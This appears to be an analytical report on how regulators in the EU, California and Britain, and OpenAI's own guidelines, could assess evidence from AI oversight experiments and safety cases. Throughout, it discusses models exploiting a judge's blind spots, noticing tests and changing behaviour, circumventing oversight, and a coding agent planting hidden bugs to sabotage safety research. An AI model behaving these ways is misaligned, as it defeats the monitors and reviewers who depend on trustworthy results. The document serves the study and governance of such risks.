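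Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and must describe and justify them. Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies also have discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. One company could choose an error rate ε of 1% and another could choose 0.01%, and the regulator would have to judge whether their reasons were good enough.

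Companies normally must have independent outsiders evaluate the model too. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions, one for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator and one for models that are "similarly safe" to a model already shown to comply. Companies establish this similarity by comparing benchmark scores and features such as the models' architecture. This comparison seems too weak to support an oversight claim, because two models with the same architecture and benchmark scores could differ greatly in how well they exploit a judge's mistakes, especially if only one had trained against that judge.

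### Powers to check the evidence

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, as the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require companies to reduce a risk. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

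With these powers, the Office could learn much more than a single oversight figure shows. If a company reported only a PGR, the Office could ask for the three scores used to calculate it, or for each judge's verdicts separated by whether the model was right. It could also have someone repeat the experiment on the released model. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office's work.

However, access does not give outside evaluators the correct answers for work that the company's own staff cannot check. They would still have to decide whether results from questions with known answers apply to that work.

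### California and Britain

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies powers to verify their claims, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026). The law is partly meant to produce evidence for later policy, because legislating too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

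This gives a developer a reason to publish oversight results even when they are too weak to establish safety. A trial in which debate failed to help reviewers would be useful to policymakers, though the developer might prefer not to mention it. Much depends on how California implements the law. Singer and colleagues say that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models, and they treat the level of detail in companies' frameworks as one of the choices still to be made. A framework that said only that the company "uses scalable oversight" would contain little that anyone could verify.

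Britain has no equivalent law. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements. They include the lack of "safety-proof evidence before release", independent verification, powers to halt a deployment, and adequate controls on training and internal use. The committee wants the government to address all ten, and proposes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm as one of several complementary approaches.

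The committee also thinks that the government, accountable to Parliament, should have the final say on acceptable risk, whereas under the European Code the company proposes and defends its own criteria. For an oversight result, the two approaches differ on who chooses ε, the limit on the error rate. A company that both measures its own error rate and sets the limit can adjust the limit to suit the measurement. A public limit announced in advance would prevent that, but to choose a sensible figure, officials would need to know enough about the system, including how many bad actions it would take to cause serious harm.

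UK AISI has to rely on voluntary cooperation for now. The committee points out that this does not guarantee access to new models before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines concern whether to continue a reinforcement learning run, an earlier decision than most of these rules address. The documentation must cover alignment training, containment of the model and live monitoring, according to Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

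Oversight results are most relevant to the training part. OpenAI wants people and automated tools to review the training data. It also wants staff to tune the graders that score the model's work and to track whether the model notices it is being tested and changes its behaviour. An experiment showing that a grader stays accurate while a model trains against it would be directly useful here, much more so than an experiment with prompted debaters, because the decision is about what further training will do.

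The monitoring is supposed to have high recall for known kinds of misbehaviour, meaning that it catches a large share of the real cases. A monitor that caught 198 of 200 known cases would have 99% recall, but it might still miss every case of a kind nobody had thought of. Training pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time.

Before senior leaders review the documentation, another member of staff looks for flaws (defeaters) in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond to it. The dissenter would find plenty to question in an oversight claim. The reviewers include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one reviewer can stop the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the argument, and OpenAI must have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security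 hole, undermines it.

After a serious incident, researchers are to look for its cause with experiments such as targeted ablations, which remove one element of training to see whether the behaviour changes. OpenAI says it will publish the findings. They might show that a faulty grader rewarded the bad behaviour, which would be strong evidence against an earlier claim that the grader was reliable.

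These guidelines are more specific about who should check the evidence than about how good it has to be. They leave the decision about how accurate a grader must be to the people with a veto, who work for the company that wants to finish the run.

### Judgements in company documents

OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the European Code. The framework covers released models and, in some cases, models OpenAI uses internally, where the concern is that they might circumvent oversight. An oversight result could therefore matter to a legal filing even if the model was never released.

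The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, shows how much can depend on the developer's judgement. Martino Lena points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes in its tests of dangerous capabilities. If a model completes 40 out of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30, it scores 70% under this rule. It would score 40% if refusals counted as failures. The higher figure is the more cautious one because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

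In an oversight experiment, the cautious convention would be to count undecided cases as incorrect. If a judge declined to rule on 30 cases out of 100, counting these as correct would exaggerate the judge's accuracy. A filing should include both the final percentage and an explanation of how undecided cases were counted.

The card also reports that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI deployed the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said that it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. The safety argument therefore depends less on monitoring and more on the model's trustworthiness, so reviewers need more evidence that training rewarded the right behaviour. A good oversight result might provide some of that evidence.

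Companies have little evidence of this kind to cite, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading company using scalable oversight protocols in production. In 2025, however, Anthropic's safety policy included the goal of developing an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). This goal is demanding, since a list of tests in which nothing went wrong would not satisfy its wording.

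Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life cycle where developers have to make value judgements. Companies would record what they decided at each point and why. These records would let outsiders see when two companies had treated refusals or undecided verdicts differently, though the proposal would not tell companies how to treat them.

### Writing an oversight claim that a regulator could assess

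Suppose a company tells the AI Office that its reviewers can catch bugs that a coding agent plants in safety research. The table applies some of the European standards to this claim. All the sentences in the table are invented, but the 45% figure comes from the debate training study by Kenton and colleagues.

| Standard | Would not meet it | Could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| External validity | "Debate training recovered 45% of the gap on mathematics problems, so our reviewers can supervise the agent." | "Our reviewers checked 3,000 changes to our own research code, each with a planted bug, and missed 45 (1.5%; 95% interval 1.1% to 2.0%)." |
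| Elicitation | "We told the agent to hide its bugs." | "Before the test, we trained the agent to hide bugs from these reviewers, and checked its best attempts against those of human experts." |
| Continued effectiveness | "The reviewers did well before release." | "We repeat the test with new bugs after each update, and suspend the agent if the interval reaches 3%." |
| Justified criterion | "We consider a 3% miss rate acceptable." | "Sabotage would take three bugs, and we stop the agent at the first one we catch." |

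Someone assessing the safety case can challenge the sentences in the right-hand column. For example, if reviewers miss 3% of bugs and their misses are independent, the chance that they miss three in a row is about one in 37,000. But if the agent exploits the same blind spot each time, the chance could be as high as 3%. The company would have to show that its reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, or justify accepting the higher figure.

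The planted bugs can be used to score reviewers only because someone knows where they are, and an agent might introduce a kind of flaw that nobody thought to plant. The claim about three bugs is also a judgement about threats, which testing the reviewers cannot confirm. So even the better sentences could fail a strict review, but the company and the regulator would at least know what they disagreed about.

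### Can anyone make a compelling case?

Some critics think better wording and more tests would not solve the problem. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a system in which a company must halt development unless it can convince outside auditors that its model is safe. Westover's main objection to the evidence is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement.

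This objection alone would not lead to dangerous deployments, because strict auditors would reject every dangerous model if no compelling case were possible. Westover's conclusion also depends on a claim about incentives. Westover expects auditors to approve dangerous models because companies will be under great pressure to continue, the arguments will be complicated and disputed, and assessments may not produce strong evidence of danger even when the danger is high. The companies would then have the auditors' approval without anyone being safer. Auditors might also favour some companies over others.

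The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming partly supports Westover, because the reviewers relied partly on subjective judgement. But they criticised the case and did not endorse it. They also had no power to stop a release, so the review does not show how auditors would behave with billions of dollars at stake.

The most disputable part of the objection is "even in theory". The debate safety case describes a possible route, but that route depends on exploration guarantees that nobody knows how to obtain. It also depends on a low-stakes setting, which probably rules out the most dangerous systems. For those systems, Westover's position currently looks hard to refute.

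Westover also notes that if a bad test result can block a release, companies have less reason to run tests in which the model might misbehave. An oversight team could comply with such a rule by testing its judges only against weak or cooperative models. The European rules on elicitation are aimed at this sort of problem, but they only help if someone enforces them.

Even a perfect way of predicting harm from deployment would not satisfy Westover, because thieves could steal a company's algorithms even if it released nothing. Westover would prefer limits that do not depend on findings about each model, such as a six-month delay before new models can be used for AI research, or a cap on the computing power spent on it. Such limits could have serious drawbacks, but they would not require proof that errors are very rare. Westover argues that recent incidents already show that continuing at full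 speed is unsafe, and it is much easier to show danger from a few failures than safety from thousands of successes.

### Publishing the evidence first

Cotra agrees that the science is immature but concludes that outside groups should act less like auditors checking a finished argument and more like scientists, who propose hypotheses about risk and look for ways to test them. For example, companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether the models are aligned or training merely taught them to do well on the benchmarks. An outside group could look for behaviour that distinguishes the two explanations.

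Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Competitors seldom share detailed safety information in private, so public reports are the main way for one company to learn what another has tried. Publication also lets scientists who do not profit from faster development examine the evidence. It exposes evaluators to criticism too, which makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly evaluator and cite its verdict.

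For oversight research, this would mean publishing transcripts, judges' instructions, failed protocols and the number of versions tested, in enough detail for another company to repeat the experiment on its own models. Repeating it would test external validity far better than arguing about whether the first company's result should transfer.

Full openness is not always possible. Cotra gives the example of METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which has an appendix on its methods but does not include the investigators' prompts or code. Readers can form their own view of what the evidence means, but they still have to trust that the investigators reported it honestly.

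Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders cannot currently confirm that the system a company tested is the one it runs, or that the published transcripts are complete. Tang compares this with software whose components each have a hash, a short code calculated from a file that almost certainly changes if the file does. A developer could publish hashes for the model, the judge's instructions and the test questions before an oversight experiment, which would make it harder to swap the test set afterwards. The hashes would not show that the questions were good, and an agent that kept training would need a new hash after every update.

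Transparency does not determine whether a company may proceed while others examine its evidence. Cotra thinks companies should slow down voluntarily when needed, and that lasting safety will probably require shared standards enforced across the industry, which publication is meant to make possible.

### Safety cases as a goal

OpenAI sees a full safety case as a goal to build towards. It says a rigorous one is hard to write because each new level of capability brings unpredictable complexity, and it expects its guidelines to change as it learns. UK AISI also takes a gradual approach in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026). It wants to work with companies to develop good practice that could later inform formal standards, and is not trying to impose requirements itself.

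Writing a safety argument now, even an incomplete one, can show people what to work on, as UK AISI's debate sketch did for exploration hacking. A company that writes down why it trusts its graders also gives people who disagree something specific to challenge. If it waited for a mature science of risk assessment before writing this down, it would still make decisions about training, but with less scrutiny.

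This is a good answer to the claim that unfinished safety cases are useless, but it does not address Westover's worry about how companies will use them. A document can be valuable for research and still be far too weak to justify a deployment. If a company treats completeness as an aspiration, it needs a separate rule for cases where an important claim has no good evidence. OpenAI's guidelines give senior reviewers a veto and provide for pausing runs when a new problem undermines the argument. They would answer Westover better if they also required a run to stop when the argument had never been adequate.
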